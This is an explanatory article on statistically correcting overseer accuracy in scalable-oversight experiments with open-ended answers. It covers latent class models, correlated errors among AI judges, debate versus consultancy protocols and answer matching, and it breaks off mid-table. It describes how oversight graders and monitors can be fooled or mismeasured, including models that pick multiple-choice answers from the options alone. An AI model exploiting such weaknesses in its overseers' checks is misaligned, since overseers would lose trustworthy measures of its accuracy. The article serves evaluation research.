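# Latent class scoring of AI oversight when answers are open-ended

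## What the standard correction needs, and where free-form answers fail to supply it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. Researchers study it with experiments in which an overseer, either a person or a weaker model, works through hard questions with help from an AI. The way the AI helps (a debate between two models, a critique, a plain chat) is the oversight protocol. The main result is the overseer's accuracy, the share of questions on which the overseer ends up right. Experimenters measure it by comparing the overseer's answers with those of experts.

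Experts make mistakes too, so the raw comparison is biased. Medical statisticians had the same problem when they judged new diagnostic tests against older, fallible ones, and they developed corrections for it. The most ambitious are latent class models, which treat the truth about each item as an unobserved category and infer it from how several raters agree. All of these corrections assume that the truth is one of a few fixed categories, such as diseased or healthy, or A, B, C or D. An explanation, a proof or a program doesn't fit that assumption.

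### Sandwiching

The usual experimental design is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a small experiment with it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The model is more capable at the task than the non-experts and less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

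Bowman and colleagues relaxed the last part by using multiple-choice questions with stored answers instead of experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and others were about long stories that participants had five minutes to search. On MMLU, participants scored 57% alone and 75% when they could chat with the model, which scored 66% at best by itself. The paper's only figure for experts is a published estimate of 90%. The researchers also dropped one person from each group of five for doing too well unaided, since a participant who scores 84% alone can't stand in for someone less capable than the model. They listed their use of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as a limitation.

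Some later work has stayed close to that format. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports nine experiments with AI-assisted raters and one without assistance. In the debate version, raters saw one AI-written case for "Accurate" and another for "Inaccurate", so they still chose from a short list of verdicts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended answers instead. Non-experts, mostly simulated by a language model, steer a stronger model towards a requirements document for a website. No answer key could list every acceptable document, so the researchers broke each intended website into small requirements and scored the share that the document met. That share was 0.50 after ordinary chat with GPT-5 and 0.67 under their own protocol. A language model, which can also make mistakes, did most of the grading.

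### Correcting for a fallible expert

A gold label is a judgement of correctness that the experimenter takes as true. A source of gold labels that makes errors is an imperfect reference standard. Two rates describe how a test errs, and in an oversight experiment the test is a grader, the person or model who accepts or rejects an answer. Sensitivity is the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and specificity is the chance that the grader rejects a wrong one.

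Ignoring the reference's errors can lead an evaluator to reject a good test. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with 200 patients, half of them ill. The accepted test catches 80 of the 100 ill patients, a new test catches 95, and neither raises a false alarm. Scored against the accepted test, though, the new one appears to have a specificity of only 84%, because it correctly flags 19 ill patients whom the accepted test missed, and these are counted as false alarms.

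The simplest correction covers yes-or-no questions. Suppose the overseer is right with probability *a* and the expert with probability *e*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

With *a* = 0.70 and *e* = 0.90 that comes to 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, so the raw score understates the overseer by four points. Multiplying out gives agreement = *a*(2*e* − 1) + 1 − *e*, and solving for *a* gives

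*a* = (agreement + *e* − 1) / (2*e* − 1)

which here is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. The division by 0.80 matters for comparisons between protocols as well, because an expert who is right nine times in ten shrinks every difference in accuracy to four fifths of its size.

Four-option questions need a small change. If wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, two wrong answers match a third of the time, so the last term becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)/3. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the stored MMLU answers were wrong. The 57% and 75% that Bowman and colleagues reported would then correspond to true accuracies of about 62% and 83%, and the benefit of assistance would grow from 18 points to 21.

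The formula relies on the overseer and expert making errors independently. Suppose the same overseer and expert answer yes-or-no questions, but the overseer fails on every question that the expert fails on, perhaps because both learned from the same misleading textbook. They agree on 80% of questions, and the formula returns 0.875 even though the overseer's accuracy is still 0.70.

Real graders also tend to be lenient or strict, which means that their two error rates differ. Rogan and Gladen covered that case in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula in a few lines. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers and *q* the share that the grader accepts.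 Accepted answers are either correct ones rightly accepted or wrong ones let through:

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If both rates equal *e*, this reduces to the earlier formula. If they differ, the same raw score can correspond to very different true accuracies. For example, if a grader accepts 66% of an overseer's answers, the overseer's true accuracy is 0.61 when the grader is lenient, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80, but 0.81 when the grader is strict, with those two rates swapped.

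Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity was about 0.97, so false positives alone could account for more than half of that figure, and the corrected figure is 2.4%. They note that the formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a test is equally likely to be positive for ill and healthy people. The result can also fall below 0 or above 1, a sign that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed score. In their view, the largest obstacle is finding error rates measured in one study that also hold in the study that uses them. In oversight work, those rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both gold labels and grader verdicts.

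### Three raters and no gold labels

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews what can be estimated from several fallible raters when there are no gold labels. Each rater has two unknowns, a sensitivity and a specificity, and the prevalence (the share of items whose true state is yes) adds one more. Two raters who say yes or no produce four patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies sum to one, so there are three free numbers for five unknowns. With three raters, there are seven of each. The minimum is therefore three raters, unless the analyst fixes some unknowns in advance or has a second population with a different prevalence.

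In their example, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. Lim and colleagues reran the analysis. If the first radiologist is treated as the gold standard, the second appears to catch 52% of cases. The three-rater model gives 63%, because it doesn't treat the first radiologist as the gold standard, and the first catches only about 75% of cases.

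How can agreement alone yield error rates? Write *p* for the prevalence and *J* for sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is the amount by which a rater's chance of saying yes goes up when the true state changes from no to yes: 0 for a coin flip, 1 for a perfect rater. Now suppose that the raters have nothing in common except the truth about the item. Then their verdicts move together only because both follow the truth, and the covariance of the verdicts of raters *j* and *k* is

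cⱼₖ = *v* Jⱼ Jₖ, where *v* = *p*(1 − *p*)

Three raters give three such covariances. Multiply the two that involve rater 1 and divide by the one that does not, and J₂ and J₃ cancel:

c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ = *v* J₁²

The three-way association among the verdicts determines the prevalence, *p*. Under the same assumption, it equals *v*(1 − 2*p*)J₁J₂J₃. Dividing it by √(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) gives (1 − 2*p*)/√*v*, which depends only on *p*. Each rater's sensitivity and specificity then follow from *p*, the rater's *J* and the rater's overall rate of saying yes. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout fits the data equally well, and analysts remove this ambiguity by assuming that raters do better than chance.

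The standard correction depends on conditional independence, meaning that once the truth about an item is fixed, raters' errors are unrelated. This assumption justifies inferring accuracy from agreement. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) tried the model on 666 subjects who had taken three hearing tests and whose true condition was on record. The first test's covariances with the other two are 0.111 and 0.104, and the covariance between those two is 0.092. So *v*J₁² is 0.126, and with an estimated prevalence of 0.54, J₁ is 0.71. That would make the first test decent, but its performance against the recorded true condition is much worse.

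| | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, true | Specificity, model | Specificity, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Test 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Test 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The first test's true *J* is 0.26, and the true prevalence is 42%. For subjects who tested positive on all three tests, the model estimated a 99% chance of hearing impairment, but only 63% were impaired. The tests shared errors, and the model could only count the resulting agreement as accuracy.

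The three verdicts could not have revealed the problem, because estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven numbers and leaves none to check the fit. A fourth rater makes a check possible, but Pepe and Janes point out that different patterns of dependence are typically impossible to tell apart in practice. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they write that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

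The independence assumption fails badly when the raters are language models. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge, ten times per item, whether a response agreed with a reference answer. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their data, ten judgements from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The standard latent class model underestimated total error in all 42 of their settings. Adding a parameter for the correlation recovers much of the loss, but requires five judgements per item instead of three.

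Using different models may not make their errors independent. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) note that models share training data and alignment procedures, so their errors may depend on each other in any way. They prove that if the panel's verdicts could have the same distribution for correct and incorrect items, every prevalence of correct items from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly. Only outside information narrows the range. For instance, if a calibration study guarantees that sensitivity and specificity are each at least 0.90, an acceptance rate of 0.66 puts the true prevalence between 0.62 and 0.73.

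### More than two categories

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, extended the idea to any fixed number of categories, *K*. With more than two categories, a rater can be wrong in several ways, so a confusion matrix replaces each rater's sensitivity and specificity. This is a *K*-by-*K* table in which row *k* lists how often the rater gives each label when the true label is *k*. For a single item, the probability that the true label is *k* and the raters give their observed labels is the share of items in category *k* multiplied by, for each rater, the entry in row *k* for the label that rater gave. Summing over *k* gives the probability of the observed labels.

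The fitting procedure starts from a rough guess at each item's true category, usually the majority label, and tallies each rater's confusion matrix as though the guess were right. It then uses those matrices to recompute the probability of each category for each item, and repeats both steps with the updated probabilities until the estimates stop changing. More accurate raters get more weight. Suppose yes and no are equally common, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 70% of the time. If the first says yes and the others say no, the probability of those answers is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 when the true category is yes and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 when it is no. The model therefore gives yes a probability of 62%, even though most raters said no.

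In Dawid and Skene's own data, five anaesthetists graded patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Walter and Irwig count 60 error rates and 3 prevalences in that problem and expect unstable estimates except in very large samples. The number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of categories, so a hundred categories and three raters would need almost 30,000 of them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to panels of AI judges that give binary verdicts, with one confusion matrix per judge and conditional independence assumed. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) stress in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the model needs a fixed number of categories that the analyst knows in advance.

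### What a categorical truth supplies

When the truth is categorical, the statistician has a list of possible answers known in advance, exactly one true answer per item, a clear way to tell whether two answers are the same, and labels that keep their meaning from item to item. Three ordinary tasks show how free-form answers lack each of these: explaining why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and writing a program that sorts customer records by surname.

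A confusion matrix needs a column for every answer an overseer might give, and nobody can list all the possible answers about the bridge in advance. Flutter, resonance, a weak deck, bad steel and sabotage are only some of them. For proofs and programs, the possibilities are endless. The two-rater formula also fails on open questions. Its term (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) assumes there is only one possible wrong answer, but on an open question two people can both be wrong and still disagree. If wrong answers never coincide, agreement in the earlier example falls from 0.66 to 0.63, and the yes-or-no formula returns 0.66 for an overseer whose accuracy is 0.70.

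The bridge question also has more than one true answer. Engineers attribute the collapse to aeroelastic flutter, a twisting motion that drew energy from the wind, but they also say that the deck was too shallow and flexible. An expert may give one answer and an overseer the other, and both are right. Similarly, there are different valid proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid multiplied a finite list of primes and added one, while Euler showed that the sum of the primes' reciprocals grows without limit. The sorting task does not specify which of two customers called Silva comes first, so programs with different outputs can both be correct. The formulas assume that when two answers differ, at least one is wrong. If an overseer and an expert are never wrong but each chooses at random between two equally likely true answers, they agree half the time. A correction that assumes the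 expert is perfect then estimates the overseer's accuracy at 50%.

Comparing two explanations takes judgement, unlike comparing two letters. A grader must decide, for example, whether "the wind made the deck twist itself apart" is the same answer as "aeroelastic flutter". Even in mathematics, Zhang and Martinez report that a standard rule-based checker reached only 67% accuracy on the easier part of their benchmark, mostly because it rejected answers that were algebraically equal to the reference but written differently. Suppose a student follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but asserts along the way that the product of the first few primes, plus one, is always prime. That is false, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. The conclusion is still true and the strategy is still Euclid's, so one grader will see Euclid's proof with a slip in it and another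 will see an invalid proof. It has been proved that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every input. Some person or system has to compare the answers, and this matcher has its own sensitivity and specificity. The measured agreement therefore reflects the errors of three parties, but the formula accounts for only two.

Finally, free-form answers can't be pooled across items. Walter and Irwig could combine all 1,692 X-rays to estimate each radiologist's error rates because thickening of the lung lining means the same thing on every film. But "flutter" answers one question about one bridge, so no other item shows how often this expert writes "resonance" when the truth is "flutter". The same is true of a particular proof or sorting routine. Multiple-choice letters have this problem too, since option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next.

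Experimenters avoid this problem by recoding every answer as correct or incorrect. Those two labels mean the same thing for every item, and the prevalence in the medical formulas becomes the overseer's accuracy, so Rogan and Gladen's correction can be used for essays and proofs. But the recoding applies one pair of error rates to very different items. A grader who would spot a false line in a ten-line proof about primes may well miss one in a forty-page proof, or pass a sorting program that crashes only on an empty list. Other graders will tend to miss the same errors. Walter and Irwig warned of this with patients, some of whom are easy to diagnose and others borderline for every clinician. Because some items are harder for all graders, their errors are correlated, which is the dependence that made three mediocre hearing tests look good.

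## Deciding what is scored and what counts as correct

Experimenters have to choose which part of the overseer's work to label correct or incorrect, and whose standard to use. They make both choices before doing any statistics, often without saying so. In the Tacoma Narrows Bridge example, an overseer can write an explanation of the collapse, accept or reject one that a model proposed, pick one from a list, or grade one from 1 to 10. The unobserved truth is different for each of these formats.

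| What the experimenter scores | Unobserved truth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own answer | Whether the answer belongs to the set of acceptable answers | Someone can tell whether any given answer belongs to that set |
| A verdict, accept or reject, on another party's answer | Whether the proposed answer is correct | Every proposed answer is either correct or incorrect, by one standard |
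| A pick from a list | Which option is correct | The list contains exactly one correct option |
| A grade | The answer's position on a scale of quality | All graders use the same scale in the same way |

For the overseer's own answer, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, define a solution to a problem *x* as valid if it belongs to *S*(*x*), the set of all valid solutions. Experimenters still need a rule for deciding what belongs in the set. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has different rules for different kinds of question. If a question has a single answer, a response fails if it offers several candidates and some are wrong. If a question has a set of correct answers, a response passes if everything in it belongs to the set, even if it leaves out most of the set. "Flutter" would therefore pass against a set that contains both flutter and the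 shallow deck, but fail against a key that lists only the deck. Ambiguous questions have their own grading instructions.

Verdicts change what the medical formulas estimate. The prevalence *p* is now the proposer's accuracy instead of the overseer's, and the overseer takes the place of the diagnostic test, with a sensitivity and a specificity:

overseer's accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity

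An overseer who accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones scores 86% if the proposer is right 74% of the time, but 78% if the proposer is right half the time. Experimenters often control how often the proposer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who use AI often just decide whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and several well-known experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Raw accuracy in such an experiment doesn't show how accurate the overseer would be with a consultant who is usually right.

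Correctness is easiest to determine when the overseer picks from a list, but having the options listed spares the overseer some of the work. Choosing between options also changes the errors the overseer makes. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models screened pairs of sentences from a grammar benchmark for faulty pairs. They caught 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs when they had to choose between the two sentences, and 38% to 52% when they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, though rating also produced more false alarms.

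A grade records more than a verdict of correct or incorrect, but graders have to agree on what the points are for. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. All three agreed that the candidate had reached the right conclusion on both parts of the question, so an experimenter who asked only about the conclusion would have recorded perfect agreement. The scores differed because the candidate had argued the good-faith exception without citing the section of the code that contains it. One examiner thought this made the reasoning unusable, and the other two took off a few points.

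### A debate study scored by verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the verdict format. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model acts as critic and can either agree or object. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model, the overseer, accepts or rejects the solution. The baseline is consultancy, which has the same solution and proposer but no critic. Here the proposer defends its own answer, so the baseline isn't put at a disadvantage by a consultant who must argue for something false.

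The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it must match a hidden grid exactly. The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1. F1 for "correct" is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that are correct and the share of correct solutions that the overseer accepts. F1 for "incorrect" works the same way with rejections, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. If a proposer is right 74% of the time, an overseer who accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

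| Proposer and critic | Overseer | Task | Share solved alone (proposer / overseer) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points |
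| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two differences are within noise, though this much data can only rule out gains above roughly three to five points. On the three pairings that improved, debate lowered the overseer's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points (higher specificity) and left its rate of rejecting correct ones roughly flat (about the same sensitivity).

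Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the overseer is with the solution alone, and the overseer must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss pairing. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the overseer had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and the study covered only five pairings.

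The size of the gain also depends on how bad the baseline is. A simpler prompt for the overseer cut the 14-point gain on the first pairing to 7.3 points. Replacing the overseer with the larger Qwen model cut it to 3.3, and the two changes together left 1.9, which is within noise. In each case debate scored about the same as before, while consultancy scored higher. The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the gain, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

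The researchers hope that critics will also help with research proposals or writing, where no program can check the result, but they say "our experiments do not test that claim".

### Who decides whether the proposed answer is correct

Asking for a verdict simplifies only the overseer's part. Scoring that verdict still requires a way to determine whether the proposed answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues used tests and hidden grids for this, and chose their tasks because those checks matched what the tasks required.

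In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, the overseer appeared to accept wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate and 30% of the time when shown only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the tasks. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the overseer approved, but the test required nine. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. The most common problem, with 552 cases, was a specification with two or more reasonable readings.

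Mathematics raised a different difficulty, because a solution can reach the right answer without proving it. In a pilot, the proposer solved an inequality by asserting that the best sequence decreases in equal steps. The critic accepted this central claim without checking it, and the final number was right. Approving that solution counts as a success if the truth variable is "the final answer is correct", but as a lapse if it is "the argument establishes the answer". The experimenter can't detect that lapse from the answer key.

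Nie and colleagues also had to decide how to treat small mistakes. They point out that an error that could cause an accident in production may be acceptable in a proof sketch. Their system therefore labels each suspected error as unreal, minor or substantial, and rejects a solution only for a substantial one. Human experts make the final decision on solutions that pass. But the line between minor and substantial is a judgement, and two careful experts can draw it in different places without either being wrong.

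### When several verdicts are reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies indeterminate items, meaning those that a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous when it gives too little context to settle what the speaker meant, and vague when a central concept, such as "stereotype", has no precise definition. "Explain why the bridge collapsed" is vague because it leaves open how deep an explanation has to go.

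The usual way to collect ratings is forced choice, where each rater must give exactly one. The alternative is a response set, where the rater marks every rating that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question there are three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. Let θ stand for the share of raters who hold each one, and let *f* be the chance that a rater who finds both reasonable says yes when forced to choose. Then

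share saying yes = θ(yes) + *f* × θ(both)

share saying no = θ(no) + (1 − *f*) × θ(both)

Guerdan and colleagues use a matrix to convert response sets into forced choices for any number of options. Suppose half the raters think only yes is reasonable, 20% think only no is, and the remaining 30% think both are and choose at random. Under forced choice, 65% say yes and 35% say no. The split would be the same if 65% thought only yes was reasonable and 35% thought only no was. The researchers prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every combination of reasonable ratings has a separate option. For a yes-or-no task, this requires a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

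Guerdan and colleagues tested ways of choosing a grader. They asked commercial language models to rate text for properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, in both forced-choice and response-set formats. For each of several measures of agreement, they picked the model that best agreed with human raters, then checked how well it decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how many outputs have the property. In the published version, with 11 rating tasks and nine models, they report that graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In an earlier version, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small, the best model by response sets, second from last.

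This happens because raters break ties differently, so two raters can find the same answers reasonable and still choose opposite ones. In the fluency task, when a model's forced-choice answer was "not fluent", the chance that it would also have listed "fluent" as reasonable ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

One weakness in the evidence is that the human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have marked both ratings. They varied that assumption over the range they had measured in models, and the 31% figure depends on people falling within that range. The method also needs a short list of options, so it suits verdicts, picks and coarse grades. In the bridge example, it can record that an expert would have equally good reason to accept or reject a particular explanation.

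### How a one-label correction misreads disagreement

Suppose three experts judge a set of proposed answers, and no expert ever gives an unreasonable verdict. Of the answers, 40% are clearly correct, 40% are clearly wrong, and 20% could reasonably go either way. Each expert decides that last group by coin flip, so any two experts agree on 90% of the answers.

Suppose we fit these verdicts with the three-rater model that Walter and Irwig reviewed, which allows only two true states. The covariance between any two experts' verdicts is 0.20. Yes and no are equally common, so *p* is 0.5, *v* is 0.25, and *J*² is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. That makes *J* 0.894, and each expert's estimated sensitivity and specificity 0.947. The model therefore estimates that each expert is wrong on about one verdict in nineteen, although none of them made an error. As with the hearing tests, three raters leave no spare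 degrees of freedom to reveal the problem.

An overseer who treats the borderline answers in the same way also gets a corrected accuracy of 94.7%, even though every verdict was defensible. The score understates accuracy by more when the experts all judge borderline answers alike. If all three reject them, they agree on every answer, and the model estimates their error rate as zero. An overseer who accepts those answers then scores 80%, and correcting for expert error doesn't change the score because the estimated error is zero.

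With more raters, methods that weight them by their agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, would tend to side with the majority. A pass mark of 5 turns the Thai examiners' grades into two acceptances and one rejection. If that pattern recurred across essays, the strict examiner would look inaccurate and have less influence on the estimated truth, even though the examiners disagreed about how much to penalize a missing citation.

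If the experts supply response sets, the experimenter can count an overseer's verdict as right whenever it belongs to the set. Everyone in the example then scores 100%. But any verdict on a borderline item also counts as right, so an overseer who flips a coin on every answer would score 60% instead of 50%. The experimenter should therefore report scores on the clear items separately, or at least state the new chance level.

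### The case for forcing a decision

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a neutral option. Bradley, Peabody and colleagues (2015) argue against it in *Rating Scales in Survey Research*. A neutral option makes a survey more comfortable, but respondents who don't want to commit themselves choose it, which can lose or distort information. An expert paid by the item has the same temptation, because marking both verdicts as reasonable is quicker than finding a flaw deep in a long answer. The response set doesn't distinguish a borderline answer from one that the expert didn't read closely.

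There is also a practical argument. Whoever uses the verdicts usually has to act on them, and Nie and colleagues show what is at stake when the action is to send a candidate proof to a human expert. If a share *p* of the candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one that gets through is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity) / (*p* × sensitivity)

Repeated voting by a language model rejected 38% of invalid solutions to a set of competition problems, with the filter set to lose no more than 5% of valid ones. Having the model propose specific errors and then check each one raised that to 70%. If one candidate in twenty were valid, experts would read about 13 candidates per valid solution with the first filter and 7 with the second. A "maybe" from the filter wouldn't save experts any work, since they either read a candidate or don't.

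Guerdan and colleagues accept that somebody must decide what counts as correct, but they want that to be the person who uses the ratings. A content moderator, for example, may want to remove anything that is toxic under some reasonable reading, whichever answer the raters would have chosen if forced to pick one. They also concede that response sets may demand more thought from human raters and so cost more, and their first recommendation is to specify the task fully wherever possible.

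This suggests treating overseers and experts differently in oversight experiments. The overseer can reasonably be required to choose a verdict, because accepting or rejecting answers is the task being studied. The experts who define the truth should be free to say that both verdicts are defensible, at least on a sample large enough to show how often that happens. A rule fixed in advance, such as accepting any explanation that is right on some reasonable reading of the question, then converts their response sets into one label per answer.

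## Matching the overseer's answer to a reference answer

When overseers write their own answers, the easiest way to score them is to have a person or a model, called the matcher, decide whether each answer is equivalent to an expert's reference answer. The matcher can tell whether two explanations of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse mean the same thing without knowing why the bridge collapsed.

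The experimenter wants to know whether the overseer's answer is correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct answer as any member of the set of correct answers to the question, much as Nie and colleagues do. Matching tests whether an answer is equivalent to one particular member of that set, which gives the same result only if every correct answer is a rewording of the same one. Even a matcher who makes no mistakes will mark an overseer wrong for blaming the bridge's shallow deck when the reference answer is flutter.

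### Equivalence runs in one direction

For years, researchers scored short answers by comparing strings. Exact match requires the same words, and token F1 gives partial credit for shared ones. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of how badly string comparison can fail. "Napoleon" gets an F1 of 0 against the reference "Napoleon's", while "P is not equal to NP" gets 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

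They instead proposed a definition under which a new answer can replace the reference if, given the question, it has at least all of the reference's relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. This relation is asymmetric. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can replace "HIV/AIDS", but "HIV/AIDS" can't replace the longer answer. Human raters who applied the definition accepted 55% of the pairs that had failed exact match, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

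*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) sorts answers into five groups by their relation to the reference. The verdicts below follow common grading instructions. For example, *Judging the Judges* (2024) tells human graders to reject "December" when the reference is "December 20" but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the addition is true.

| Relation | Overseer's answer | Reference answer | Usual verdict |
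|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.5–1.4 m | 50–140 cm | Accept |
| More specific | December 20, in Paris | December 20 | Accept |
| Coarser | Melbourne | Moonee Ponds | Reject |
| Partial | A river's mouth | The river's source and mouth | Reject |
| Different | Columbus | Cleveland | Reject |

Extra detail is common, and exact match rejects answers that contain it. When annotators rechecked a sample of answers for *CFMatch* (2024), 52.4% were correct answers with additional correct information.

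The asymmetry affects the score even if nobody makes a mistake. Imagine that an overseer and an expert are always right about where people come from, but each names the suburb half the time and the city the other half. The overseer fails whenever the expert names the suburb and the overseer names the city, which is a quarter of the time, so the overseer scores 75% despite always being right. An overseer who always named the suburb would score 100%, and one who always named the city would score 50%. An oversight protocol that leads people to write more detailed answers can therefore raise their score without making them more accurate.

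Experimenters also have to decide how much error to accept. Chandak and colleagues allowed a relative error of 1% in numerical answers. The grading rule in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) allowed an error of one month in questions about time, so "three months" passed when the reference was "two months".

### What a list of options gives away

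The usual way to avoid matching answers to a reference is to offer multiple-choice options. Chandak and colleagues tested how much the options alone reveal by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right one without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
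| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

One chemistry question in MMLU-Pro asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly at constant temperature. The answer is 0, the only option without a unit. When Gemma 3 27B was given the question without the options, it left out the entropy change of the surroundings and answered 2.89 J/K. Anyone who could see the options would have known this was wrong, because it isn't one of them.

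These accuracies come from models trained on the options, which extract more from them than a model ordinarily would. Without training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But stronger models can find a lot without training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 got 55.7% on the ARC benchmark's science questions from the options alone.

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question is not always cheating. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give the example of the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question was probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* counts only the first as a shortcut. It also found that adding harder wrong options can backfire, as when the extra options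 a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro left some questions with more than one correct answer.

### How well matchers match

To compare ways of grading, Chandak and colleagues took the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A rule-based program that compares mathematical expressions with the reference supplied the true grades. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

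π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If *c* is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates, chance agreement is *c*² + (1 − *c*)². A grader earns no credit under π for accepting every answer, as with macro-F1. When 70% of answers are correct, such a grader gets a π of −0.18.

| How the answer was graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
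| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
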